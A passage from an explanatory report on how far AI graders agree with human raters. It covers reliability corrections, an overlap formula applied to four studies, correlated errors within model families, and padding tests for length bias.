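Random variation in the students' scores could explain much of this. If two students correlate at 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of 0.23. Even a grader that measured exactly what the students had in common would correlate with that average at no more than 0.48. After correcting for pooling, the models' correlations with a single student were about 0.10 to 0.21, which is at least as high as the students' alpha with one another.

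The students' alpha was low partly because most of their scores were high and so varied little. Their scores were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time. The study is a good reason not to treat agreement between models as proof of validity, but it doesn't show that the models were worse than the students at judging the reasoning.

### Keeping the sources of agreement apart

A school can keep an AI grader from influencing its teachers by having them mark the essays before anyone sees the grader's marks. If it lets them revise their marks afterwards, it should keep both versions. The first marks show how well the teachers agree independently, and the difference between the versions shows how far they moved towards the grader. A few teachers should also mark the essays a second time without seeing the grader's marks, because people change some of their marks even when they haven't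 seen anyone else's.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) kept human and AI raters separate in *M-GATE*. Models translated English sentences into another language and back, and three professional linguists and three small models scored how well the results kept the original meaning. The linguists scored 300 translations without seeing the models' scores or one another's.

Separate coefficients for human–human, human–AI and AI–AI pairs show whether a rise in the overall coefficient comes from AI graders agreeing with each other. They also allow a rough estimate of how much the two kinds of rater have in common:

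overlap = (human–AI) / √( (human–human) × (AI–AI) )

This is the correlation between what the humans agree about and what the AI graders agree about, after removing each rater's individual errors. For the identical graders in the first example, it is 0.30/√(0.50 × 1.00) = 0.42. The next table applies the formula to the four studies, including only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for Mao. The formula assumes correlations, so the results are only approximate where a study reports kappa or alpha.

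| Study | Human–human | AI–AI | Human–AI | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao (astronomy questions) | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Afrasyab (medical replies) | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Raina and colleagues (legal reasoning) | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Burkert and colleagues (translations) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

In all four studies, the AI graders agreed with one another more than the humans did, but the causes differed between studies. The models that scored translations mostly agreed about the same things as the linguists, with less individual error, and their average correlated with the linguists' average at 0.78. The models that judged astronomy questions mostly agreed about something that the two humans didn't share.

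The result for legal reasoning is the least certain. If the students' correlation with one another were 0.15 instead of 0.09, the overlap would fall from 0.80 to about 0.65. Even an overlap of 1 wouldn't prove that the scores were valid, because it would also rise if the human and AI graders all rewarded length.

A school can limit the influence of near copies by averaging the marks from models of the same family and counting the result as one rater. In the first example, this would raise the signal share with four copies from 0.50 to 0.74. *SynthAVE* (2026) supports this approach. It used 21 AI graders to check product data for online shops, and their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

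Giving each model family one vote doesn't make the votes independent. If errors correlate at 0.34 across families, even an unlimited number of families would be worth only about 2.9 independent votes. Kohli found a smaller difference, with correlations of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the panel's effective votes from 2.2 to 1.9. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also reports that mixing families doesn't restore independence when the models share a prompt. A school should also limit the total weight of its AI graders, however many companies they come from.

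To find mistakes that the teachers and the AI grader share, the school needs some items with known answers. For example, it can add a few sentences of padding to an essay and check whether the mark goes up, which it shouldn't, because padding doesn't improve the essay. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested models with padded answers and measured a length bias of 0.547 for a very small model and still about 0.13 for stronger ones.

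Teachers should mark the padded essays too, but no teacher should see both versions of the same essay, because they might recognise it. If the two marks typically differ by about 0.6 points for other reasons, 50 pairs of essays would usually be enough to detect an average gain of a quarter of a point from padding.

Mao paired each astronomy question with papers retrieved for a different question, so the right label was nearly always "not addressed". GPT-4.1 labelled the question as addressed or at least raised in 74 per cent of the real pairings, but also in 20 per cent of the mismatched ones. A second model with the same weakness would have agreed with GPT-4.1 on many of those false positives, and that agreement would have raised their kappa.
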